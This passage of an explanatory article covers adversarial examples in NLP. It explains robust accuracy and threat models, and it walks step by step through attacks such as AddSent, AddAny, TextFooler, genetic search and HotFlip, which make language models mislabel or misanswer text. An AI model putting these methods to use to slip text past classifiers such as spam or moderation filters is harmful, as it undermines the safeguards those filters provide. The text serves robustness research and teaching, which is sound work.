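# Adversarial examples as a measure of robustness in language models

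## What is an adversarial example in text?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model fail, although the right answer is still clear to a person. The alteration is called a perturbation, and it can be anything from one changed character to an added sentence. The procedure that chooses it is called an adversary or an attack. Some people attack for gain, such as spammers who reword a message until it gets past the filter. Researchers use the same procedures to measure how much a model's performance depends on the exact wording of its input.

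### Ordinary tests and three common tasks

To test a model, developers usually collect items with known answers, train the model on most of them and hold out the rest as a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered test items that the model gets right. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the open-source attack library TextAttack, gives the example of a model that sorted film reviews and got 157 of 200 right, a clean accuracy of 78.5%.

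That program was a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list. A classifier typically computes a confidence score for each label. The scores add up to 100%, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. That label can be wrong even when its score is high.

Three tasks come up again and again in this research:

- In sentiment classification, the model decides whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. "This movie had terrible acting" is negative.
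- In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" entails "A runner wants to head for the finish line".
- In reading comprehension, the model answers a question from a paragraph. If the paragraph has Nikola Tesla leaving Gospić for Prague in January 1880, the answer to "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" is Prague.

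### From images to text

The idea comes from image classification. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that very slight changes to a picture's pixels could make a neural network mislabel it, even when the network had labelled the original correctly. On some datasets people could not tell the altered picture from the original. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to find such changes and an explanation of why they exist.

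Their method uses the gradient, a set of numbers giving, for each pixel, how quickly the model's error grows as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the error that training is meant to reduce and η the resulting perturbation. The perturbation works mainly because many small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of average size 0.5 and sums the results. Changing each pixel by 0.01, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the sum by 50. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel out.

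Goodfellow and colleagues tested classifiers on altered images of handwritten digits. A simple model that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on altered ones, so high accuracy on ordinary images did not show that it was robust. A stronger network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The alterations were visible, because each pixel's brightness changed by a quarter of the range from white to black, but people could still read the digits easily.

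An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but cannot change the word "terrible" by a similarly small amount. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which an attacker can change slightly. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that this is not enough, because swapping words for their neighbours in the embedding space without regard for syntax produces sentences that look odd to a reader.

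A second difficulty, which matters more for measurement, is that any change to a text is visible and even a small one can reverse the meaning, as "install" and "uninstall" show. Researchers working with images could assume that a tiny perturbation left the correct label unchanged, but this assumption often fails for text. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) cites a study of existing techniques in which a significant portion of the altered examples no longer had their original label.

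Researchers therefore need a standard other than invisibility. TextAttack sorts attacks by the standard they use. Some search for a text that looks like the original, perhaps with a letter or two out of place, while others search for a text with the same meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes defining both kinds of adversarial example as perturbations that fool the model and meet stated constraints on meaning, grammar, overlap with the original and how suspicious they look to a reader.

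Alzantot and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier that was 90% accurate on unaltered text. It labelled one hostile film review negative with 78.0% confidence. After the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters", the classifier labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence. The altered version contains the clumsy phrase "the one part I regarded slightly funny", but hardly anyone would take the review for praise.

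Their inference model had a clean accuracy of 83%. It judged with 86% confidence that the sentence about the runner in purple entailed the hypothesis. When the attack changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis alone, the answer became "contradiction", with a confidence of 43%. (With three labels to choose from, 43% can be enough to win.)

### Oversensitive and overstable models

In both of those cases, the model was oversensitive, meaning that it changed its answer although the meaning had stayed the same. An overstable model has the opposite fault and keeps its answer although the meaning has changed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, drew the distinction with two sentences. In one, Tesla moves to the city of Chicago in 1880, and in the other, someone called Tadakatsu moves there in 1881. The sentences share most of their words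 but describe different events, and an overstable model treats them as equivalent.

Overstability can be hard to recognize because it sometimes appears as a changed answer. Adding the sentence about Tadakatsu to the paragraph about Tesla and Prague doesn't change where Tesla moved in 1880, so the right answer is still Prague. A model that switches to "Chicago" does so because it could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only looks like it does. Jia and Liang based their 2017 experiment on distracting sentences of this kind.

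Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested for both faults. Their "Should-Not-Change" edits keep the meaning, as when "She bought a bike" becomes "She purchased a bicycle", while their "Should-Change" edits alter it, as when "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee". They scored one model, which produced replies in technical-support chats, on how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in the real replies.

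This model scored 5.94 out of 100 on unaltered chats. Its score fell to 4.25 on machine-written paraphrases, a sign of oversensitivity. Negating the main verb should also have lowered the score, because the old reply no longer fitted, but the score was 6.06. The model's baseline was so low that these results reveal little about the size of either fault, though they do show that one model can have both.

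A program that ignored its input and always gave the same answer would pass any test made only of harmless edits, so there is good reason to test for both oversensitivity and overstability. Wang and colleagues call the two lines of work complementary and recommend pursuing both. Some test sets already measure the two faults separately. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, has one subset for each, and its baseline models' performance dropped more on the overstability subset.

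Both faults persisted in large language models through at least 2025. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by between 6 and 10 percentage points, although some answers changed from wrong to right. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models were typically more consistent across paraphrases, though still not fully consistent.

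Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six models for overstability, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They changed a decisive word in programming problems, such as "max" to "min", and ran the models' code against the tests for the original problems. Code that still passed had solved the old task and ignored the edit. Only 54% of the programs failed those tests, which Ismailov and Asanova count as adapting to the new wording. That figure probably overstates how often the models adapted, because broken programs would also fail the old tests.

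### Robustness to a stated set of changes

A model that copes with paraphrases may still fail on typos, so "this model is robust" is an incomplete claim until someone states which changes it covers. Write P(x) for the set of allowed versions of an input x, with x itself among them, and suppose that all of them have the same correct answer y. The model f is robust on that item if it answers y for every version in P(x). Its robust accuracy is the share of the N test items on which this holds:

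$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x' \in P(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

The term in bold equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the formula takes the minimum over P(x), the model gets no credit for an item if it fails on any version. Adding more versions to P(x) can therefore lower robust accuracy but never raise it, so a researcher who allows few changes will tend to report a higher figure for the same model than one who allows many. The same principle applies to edits that are meant to change the meaning, except that the correct answer has to change along with the input.

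In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state these conditions in a threat model, which covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. In image research, the capabilities are often given as one number, the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Carlini and colleagues consider a threat model necessary for robustness research to be scientific. Unless researchers specify which changes the attacker may make, their robustness claim can be refuted either by any experiment or by none.

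The choice of set also determines what a test is about. Take the review "The plot was terrible", which a sentiment classifier should label negative in each of these versions:

| Perturbation | Altered review | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | The plot was terrbile. | The model cannot recover a word from damaged spelling. |
| Synonym | The plot was dreadful. | The model depends on a particular word for an opinion that several words can express. |
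| Added sentence | The plot was terrible. The popcorn was wonderful. | The model does not connect praise with the thing being praised. |

Success on one row is weak evidence of success on the others. For example, a spellchecker placed in front of the classifier would repair the typo but leave the other two versions unchanged.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested language models on dilemmas, then repeated the test with 262 reworded prompts. It found no statistically reliable shift in behaviour across four models. The paper treats this as evidence of robustness to the rewordings tested, but explicitly not to arbitrary rewording.

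### What the attacker can see

The remaining part of a threat model is the attacker's knowledge. *Learning to Attack* (2020) distinguishes four levels of access to the model.

An attacker may have no access to the model. One of Jia and Liang's adversaries, for example, added a distracting sentence without querying the model. Such attacks can work because different models tend to share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that an image made to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data.

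An attacker who can see only a model's outputs can submit a text, read the answer and try again. Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot through its website has this kind of access. A failed attempt gives little guidance, because an unchanged label does not show whether the last edit came close to changing it.

Confidence scores provide that guidance. If replacing one word lowers the score for "negative" from 78% to 70%, the attacker keeps the replacement and looks for another. Alzantot and colleagues had this level of access but no knowledge of the model's design, parameters or training data. According to *Learning to Attack*, attacks that rely on outputs or scores normally need thousands of queries to reach a high success rate.

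Computing gradients requires full access to the model's parameters, which researchers call white-box access. Anything less is a form of black-box access. With gradients, an attacker can estimate the effect of changing each part of the input in a single calculation, while attackers without gradients must test changes one at a time.

When measuring robustness, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker with complete knowledge. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not follow. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly argues for white-box tests because they permit the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement. Full access helps less with text than it did with images.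 A gradient gives a direction in which to move a word's embedding, but the attacker still has to find a real word that lies in that direction and fits the sentence.

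## What does adversarial evaluation measure that test accuracy does not?

An ordinary test compares a model's answers with answers that people wrote in advance. Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, argued that a good result on such a test shows only that the model can reproduce what certain annotators, with certain training and limited time, would have written about certain texts. A research field that reuses one test set for years may also fit its models to the quirks of that set.

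Smith proposed giving researchers opposing roles. One researcher, or that researcher's program, takes a genuine sentence and makes a corrupted version of it. Another receives both sentences in random order and has to pick out the fake. Smith named the corrupter Zellig, after the linguist Zellig Harris, and the detector Claude, after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. (The chatbot came a decade later.) A third participant, John, selects the genuine sentences and can choose ones that illustrate a particular feature of language. The score is the share of N rounds in which Claude finds the fake:

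$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[z_n = y_n\right]$$

yₙ is the fake in round n, and zₙ is Claude's choice. Claudes compete with each other for a high S against the same Zellig, and Zelligs compete with each other for a low S against the same Claude.

A value of S is hard to interpret without knowing which Claude and which Zellig produced it. If Zellig produces random letters, every Claude wins easily, and if Zellig just copies the sentence, no Claude can do better than chance. Smith wanted corruptions that fool some current models more than others, so that S could be used to compare them. He also reported a colleague's concern that researchers might focus on improving S and neglect language itself.

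Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment also sets a text-altering program against a model, but the model's task is still reading comprehension rather than detecting the alteration.

### Cues that predict the answer

The main argument for adversarial evaluation is that models can do well on a test by relying on cues. A cue is a feature of the input that occurs with the right answer on most test items but doesn't make that answer right.

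*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) described such a cue in SQuAD, the Stanford dataset that Jia and Liang used. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a run of words from the paragraph. One question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The paragraph lists several buildings, each followed by its dates. A program can find the answer, "1688-1692", by looking for a date near the words "St. Kazimierz Church", without working out what the dates refer to.

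Weissenborn and colleagues designed a simple neural network, FastQA, around this rule of matching the answer type and nearby words. It scored almost as well as the best systems of the time. When they checked 50 of its correct answers by hand, 44 fit the rule. The rule also explained 35 of the 55 errors they examined. One error was on a question about the date of Fresno's record low temperature, where the passage also gave the date of the record high.

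People who write test items can accidentally leave cues to the answers. For the large inference datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, but the classifier labelled 67% of one dataset, SNLI, correctly without seeing the premises. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%.

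The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses had habits, such as using negation to contradict a premise. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Negation was a strong sign of contradiction across the dataset. One of the best inference models of the time had an accuracy of 86.5% on the SNLI test set, but 72.7% on the items misclassified by a classifier that saw only the hypothesis.

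A held-out test set doesn't expose a shortcut if developers split one dataset into training and test items, because both parts contain it. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) notes this in its analysis of fake-news and sarcasm detectors. Visual benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. According to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), the answer to more than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of visual understanding, is "2".

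Researchers can measure how much a model relies on a cue by removing the cue and testing the model again. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) did this with a task in which a model receives a claim and a reason and must choose which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

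BERT, a language model released in 2018, scored 77% on this task in its best run, three points below untrained people. But when only one of the two statements contained "not", that statement was correct 61% of the time. BERT still scored 71% when Niven and Kao withheld the claim and the reason, which left it with no argument to complete.

They then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For example, when the claim changes from "Google is not a harmful monopoly" to "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right answer becomes the statement that all other search engines redirect to Google. In the enlarged set, "not" was equally common in right and wrong answers. The accuracy of BERT's best run fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

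### Two formulas and two requirements

Niven and Kao's method depends on the structure of one dataset. Jia and Liang gave a more general definition. Let f be the model and let each test item consist of a paragraph p, a question q and a correct answer a. Standard accuracy is the average score over the test set D:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big((p,q,a),\,f\big)$$

For adversarial accuracy, an adversary A first replaces each item with an altered one. It may consult the model while doing so:

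$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\,f\big)$$

The function v scores a single answer. For SQuAD it is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model outputs "quarterback John Elway", two of its three words are right (a precision of 2/3) and no word is missing (a recall of 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.8, which researchers usually report as 80.

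Both formulas average over the same items, so the difference between them comes from the alterations. Adversarial accuracy can be higher than robust accuracy, since the adversary may miss an allowed version that makes the model fail.

Jia and Liang set two requirements for the adversary. Its items must be valid, meaning that a person would still judge the stated answer to be correct, because otherwise the test would penalize a model for being right. The items must also be close to the originals, though Jia and Liang did not define closeness precisely. Without this requirement, the adversary could lower any model's score by substituting an unrelated, harder question, and the drop would not show how the model had answered the original.

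Jia and Liang left the original paragraph unchanged and added a distracting sentence at the end, since one in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it stands for. The altered item is valid as long as the added sentence does not contradict the correct answer. Paraphrasing the paragraph would have kept the test items close to the originals, but reliable automatic paraphrasing was difficult in 2017.

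### How AddSent, AddOneSent and AddAny work

The main adversary, AddSent, builds its distracting sentence from the question. Jia and Liang illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. AddSent changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with their neighbours in an embedding space. The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
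2. It chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang had prepared one fake answer for each of 26 types, and in this case it is "Central Park".
3. It applies some 50 handwritten rules to turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others then discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer.

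AddSent tries each remaining version (up to five) on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If none remain, it returns the original paragraph, so the adversarial score can include some unaltered items.

AddOneSent uses the same sentences but picks one at random. It never queries the model, so every model faces the same altered paragraphs.

AddAny drops the grammar requirement and adds ten words in any order. It starts with ten random common words and, in each round, goes through the positions one at a time. For each position, it tries 20 more common words and every word in the question, then keeps the word that most reduces the expected F1 score, calculated from the model's confidence in each possible answer. The search ends when the model's top answer shares no words with the correct one, or after six rounds. If the first three rounds fail, AddAny starts four more random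 sequences alongside the first. The search can take thousands of model queries for one question.

### Lower scores and a different ranking

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models with AddSent and AddOneSent on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. They had looked at only four of the models while designing the adversaries. AddSent reduced the models' average F1 score from 75.4 to 36.4, and none of the models was robust.

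AddAny needs a model's confidence scores, which not all the models provided, so Jia and Liang ran it only on the original four. Those models' average score was 75.7 on unaltered paragraphs, 31.3 under AddSent and 6.7 under AddAny. A variant of AddAny that drew on common words but not on words from the question still lowered the average to 46.1.

The sixteen models' scores average 46.6 under AddOneSent. Adding a random distracting sentence therefore reduced their average by 28.8 points, about three-quarters of the loss under AddSent. Trying several sentences and keeping the one that gave each model its lowest score reduced the average by another 10.2 points. Most of the loss came from a weakness that Jia and Liang could exploit without knowing anything about the particular model.

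Some models lost more than others, as a selection of the scores shows. "Ensemble" means several trained copies of a model answer together.

| Model | Unaltered | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| SEDT (ensemble) | 80.1 | 46.5 | 35.0 |
| BiDAF (ensemble) | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader (single) | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| BiDAF (single) | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
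| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |

Accuracy on unaltered paragraphs did not reveal how some models would rank under AddSent. ReasoNet scored highest on unaltered paragraphs, 2.6 points ahead of the single Mnemonic Reader, but was 7.2 points behind it under AddSent. Dynamic Chunk Reader rose from fifteenth place to eighth and overtook SEDT, which had led it by more than ten points on unaltered paragraphs.

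With 1,000 questions, a score near 40 has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small differences in the table, such as the one between the two BiDAF models under AddSent, could easily be chance. Mnemonic Reader's lead is too large to be chance. Jia and Liang suggest that it came from a component that relates distant parts of the paragraph, which may have helped the model find all the evidence for the correct answer. They did not test this explanation.

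### Were people fooled too?

If the added sentences also misled people, the models' low scores would be weak evidence about the models. Jia and Liang therefore showed each paragraph and question to three crowd workers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 79.5 under AddSent. This 13.1-point drop is much smaller than the models' 39.0-point drop, but it is still large, given that the added sentences are not supposed to mislead people.

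Much of the fall came from the way AddSent keeps score. It counts the worst result on up to five versions of an item, and people make occasional slips whatever they are reading. Suppose that someone errs on 5% of trials, independently each time. The chance of at least one error in five trials is

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.226$$

A person who has a 5% chance of a careless slip each time they answer would score 95% on one version of each question but only 77.4% on the worst of five, even if the added sentences had no effect. A model of the kind tested here always gives the same answer to the same text, so it does not lose points through careless slips.

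If people had made errors independently in each trial, at the same rate as on the original paragraphs, five trials would have lowered their score to about 68. The actual drop was smaller. Some questions had fewer than five versions, and people probably tend to get the same difficult questions wrong each time.

AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison because people and models each see one version. People's scores dropped 3.4 points, to 89.2, while the sixteen models' scores dropped 28.8 points on average. The kinds of mistakes also differed. When Jia and Liang's four main models got a question wrong under AddSent after first answering it correctly, they took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases. People who went wrong after first being right took their answer from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases.

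Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble. One arguably answered the question, because AddSent had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had minor grammatical errors, such as the claim that the Alaskan Archipelago "are made up almost entirely of hamsters". They did not test people on AddAny's word strings because that would have required far too many queries, but they checked 100 by hand and found none that contradicted the answer.

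### Shared and individual weaknesses

A low score under attack can reflect a weakness that many models share or a quirk of one model. Checking whether adversarial examples transfer from one model to another helps to separate the two. Jia and Liang generated examples against each of their four main models, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, and then tested all four on every set.

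AddSent's examples transferred well between models. Models scored between 31.6 and 40.3 on examples made against another model, not far above the 27.3 to 34.3 they scored on examples made against themselves. AddAny's examples transferred less well. The single BiDAF model scored 4.8 on examples made against it but 57.1 on those made against the single Match-LSTM model.

The very low scores under AddAny were thus largely specific to the model under attack. They show how badly an attacker could make that model perform, but they are a poor guide to the weaknesses it shared with other models. Still, strings chosen to fool a different network did some harm, lowering the single BiDAF's score from 75.5 on unaltered paragraphs to 57.1.

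### Training on the adversary's examples

If the models failed only because they had never seen distracting sentences, training on some should help. Jia and Liang retrained the single BiDAF model on the original data plus raw AddSent sentences, which crowd workers had not edited. For comparison, they trained a second copy on the original data alone.

| Test | Original training | With AddSent examples |
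|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The AddSent score doubled, and clean accuracy barely fell. Jia and Liang then tried AddSentMod, which puts the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" where AddSent had "Jeff Dean". On AddSentMod, the retrained model did only about five points better than the other copy. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers.

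More varied training data removed much of this problem. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, repeated the test with a stronger model. After training on AddSent examples, the model scored 79.6 when the distracting sentence came at the end of the paragraph and 52.0 when it came at the beginning. They then placed the sentence at random positions in the training examples and drew fake answers from the whole dataset. The model trained on these examples scored between 76.0 and 77.5 on AddSent and three variants of it, including AddSentMod. It scored 83.5 on unaltered paragraphs, about a point lower than without adversarial training.

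So a model of that generation could learn to handle this type of distraction when it could not identify the distracting sentence by position or wording. However, all four tests used sentences built with AddSent's method, so success on them does not guarantee success against other kinds of added text.

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) diagnoses why a model fails on adversarial examples by fine-tuning it on a small number of them, then testing it again on both the original and the adversarial test sets. If the adversarial score recovers and the original score holds, the training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model may be unable to handle such inputs. A fall in the original score suggests that different patterns predict the correct answers in the two datasets.

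Inference models easily learned to handle the added phrase "and false is not true" through fine-tuning, and one recovered over 90% of its lost performance with only 100 examples. Fine-tuning barely helped with misspelled words. With the SQuAD distractors, 400 examples closed more than 60% of BiDAF's performance gap but lowered its score on the original questions by 7%. Liu and colleagues think BiDAF had probably also exploited the fixed position of the distracting sentence.

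### What the experiment says about understanding

Jia and Liang wanted a test that would reward real understanding of language. Their results support the more limited conclusion that the reading-comprehension models of 2017 were often overstable, and that their scores on the ordinary test did not show this.

A correct answer under AddSent does not prove understanding either. The question shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the cases where the BiDAF ensemble withstood the attack, compared with 21.0% of the cases where it failed. The model may sometimes have avoided the distracting sentence because the shared words were a stronger cue to the right one. It also did better on short questions, where changing one word could make the distracting sentence look little like the question.

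The experiment also cannot establish a permanent limit of neural networks, because it tested only the models of its time. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complains that later papers cited the experiment as evidence about current systems, although it predated language models with large-scale pretraining and models from 2019 had already halved the error rate.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "understanding". Bowman discusses an argument by Bender and Koller that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if meaning is the relation between language and the world outside it. He accepts the argument under that definition, but points out that it doesn't imply anything about how well such a system will do on tasks that consist entirely of text. Adversarial accuracy is therefore not evidence for or against the argument, but it can help show whether a model's answers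 depend on the information that should determine them.

Even for that question, a model that relies on cues may also be able to work without them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on inference items too new to have been in their training data. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, and volunteers checked them. The items include 168 in the style of MultiNLI, a dataset known for its cues, and 148 written under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues.

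When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the items with cues and 37–57% on the others. When they instead kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed cues such as "not" and "never", the seven models tested did worse on the items that had contained cues than on the others. Both results suggest that the models were using the cues. But all eight models also answered 93–98% of the intact items without the usual cues correctly, so they could draw the inferences without them.

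Talman and Chatzikyriakidis regard understanding as a matter of degree and conclude that a benchmark score neither confirms nor refutes it. Their new items were easy and most had been checked by only one volunteer, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between the two kinds of item, which appeared in every model.

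## How are adversarial examples generated?

Most attacks are programs that try altered versions of a text until one makes the model fail. There are usually too many versions to try them all. If each word in a 20-word review has 50 possible substitutes, the review has more than 10³⁴ versions. Even if the program may replace at most three words, there are about 143 million, so it needs a way to find one that makes the model fail after testing very few.

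### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, treat this as a combinatorial search problem. Their library builds every attack from four interchangeable parts:

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. Against a classifier, the goal can be any wrong label or one particular wrong label.
- The constraints exclude alterations that the researcher does not want to count, such as replacing a noun with a verb or changing more than a fifth of the words.
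- The transformation produces candidates, for example every version of the text in which a thesaurus synonym replaces one word.
- The search method decides which candidates to try on the model and which of them to alter further.

Given a model F and an original text x, the attack looks for an altered text x′ such that

$$G(F, x') = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad C_i(x, x') = 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

G equals 1 when the model's output meets the goal, and each Cᵢ equals 1 when x′ satisfies that constraint. If the goal is to produce any wrong answer, G(F, x′) = 1 whenever F(x′) differs from the correct answer y.

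An attack's transformation and constraints determine which texts it can produce, and its search method determines which of those it examines. An attack can therefore fail because no damaging text exists within its limits or because the search missed one. AddAny, which searches position by position, fits the same scheme.

Published attacks share many components. Eight of the 16 that Morris and colleagues rebuilt use the same search method, which ranks the words of a text by their influence on the model and changes them in that order. TextFooler is a good example.

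### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who sees a model's confidence scores but not its parameters or training data. TextFooler begins by deleting each word w in turn from the text X and recording how far the model's confidence in the correct label Y falls:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence for the new label to the word's importance score, which moves the word further up the ranking. It then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

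For example, a two-label classifier rates the review "A dull film with a terrible ending" as negative with 92% confidence. The confidence and similarity values in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | 61% | 0.31 |
| dull | 74% | 0.18 |
| ending | 90% | 0.02 |
| film | 91% | 0.01 |

TextFooler starts with "terrible" and looks for a substitute:

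1. It collects up to 50 of the nearest words in an embedding space designed to place synonyms close together. Each must have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to "terrible". (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction; 1 means exactly the same.)
2. It keeps only words with the same part of speech, so "terribly" drops out.
3. It puts each remaining word into the review and compares the new sentence with the original, using a model that converts whole sentences into lists of numbers. Suppose the threshold is 0.80. "Frightening" scores 0.71 and drops out.
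4. It runs the classifier on the versions that are left. If any of them gets the wrong label, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Substituting "horrible" leaves the confidence at 89%, and substituting "dreadful" lowers it to 70%. The label is still negative, so TextFooler keeps "dreadful" and tries to replace the next word, "dull".

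| New version | Similarity to the original | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| A boring film with a dreadful ending | 0.90 | 64% |
| A drab film with a dreadful ending | 0.88 | 45% |
| A subdued film with a dreadful ending | 0.83 | 38% |

Two of these versions flip the label to positive. TextFooler returns the one with "drab" because it is closer to the original review, although "subdued" lowered the model's confidence in the negative label more. The attack used 13 queries: one for the original review, seven for the deletions and five for the substitutes. It would have failed if it had run out of words to replace before the label flipped.

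Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against a BERT classifier on film-review sentences averaging 20 words. The attack changed 16.7% of the words, used 166 queries per review, and lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Most of the drop therefore came from finding the few words the classifier relied on. Removing TextFooler's sentence-similarity check lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%.

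A successful TextFooler attack suggests that the model has tied an opinion or a logical relation to particular words. These words can vary between models. Jin and colleagues gave long film reviews altered to fool one model to two other models, which still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly. Examples transferred better in natural language inference, where models correctly labelled between 49% and 68% of the examples altered to fool another model.

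An attack can work better on one label than another. TextFooler easily made a fake-news detector label real articles as fake, but making it label fake articles as real was much harder. Overall adversarial accuracy doesn't show such differences.

### Genetic search

TextFooler visits each word only once, so an early substitute stays in the text even if another would have worked better with later changes. The genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues avoids this by developing 60 altered versions of a text in parallel. Like TextFooler, it needs only the target model's confidence scores.

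Each version starts as the original text with one word replaced. The program picks the word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms, and a language model screens out substitutes that don't fit the context. The program scores every version by the target model's confidence in the wrong label the attacker wants. High-scoring versions are more likely to become parents of the next generation. A child takes each of its words from one of two parents at random and then receives one more substitution. The best version passes unchanged into each new generation, and the search stops after 20 generations if it hasn't succeeded.

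Genetic search can combine word changes from two parent sentences. If one parent reads "A drab film with a terrible ending" and the other reads "A dull film with a dreadful ending", their child may contain both "drab" and "dreadful". The search can therefore expose failures that occur only when several harmless-looking changes appear together.

Alzantot and colleagues' attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A simpler version, which made one substitution after another without a population, succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. But that version chose which words to replace at random, so the comparison doesn't show that genetic search is better than TextFooler's ranking.

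### Gradients and character edits

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients, and so needed full access, to attack a classifier that reads news text character by character. The classifier represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one position to another. The gradient gives an estimate of the resulting change in the model's error J:

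$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

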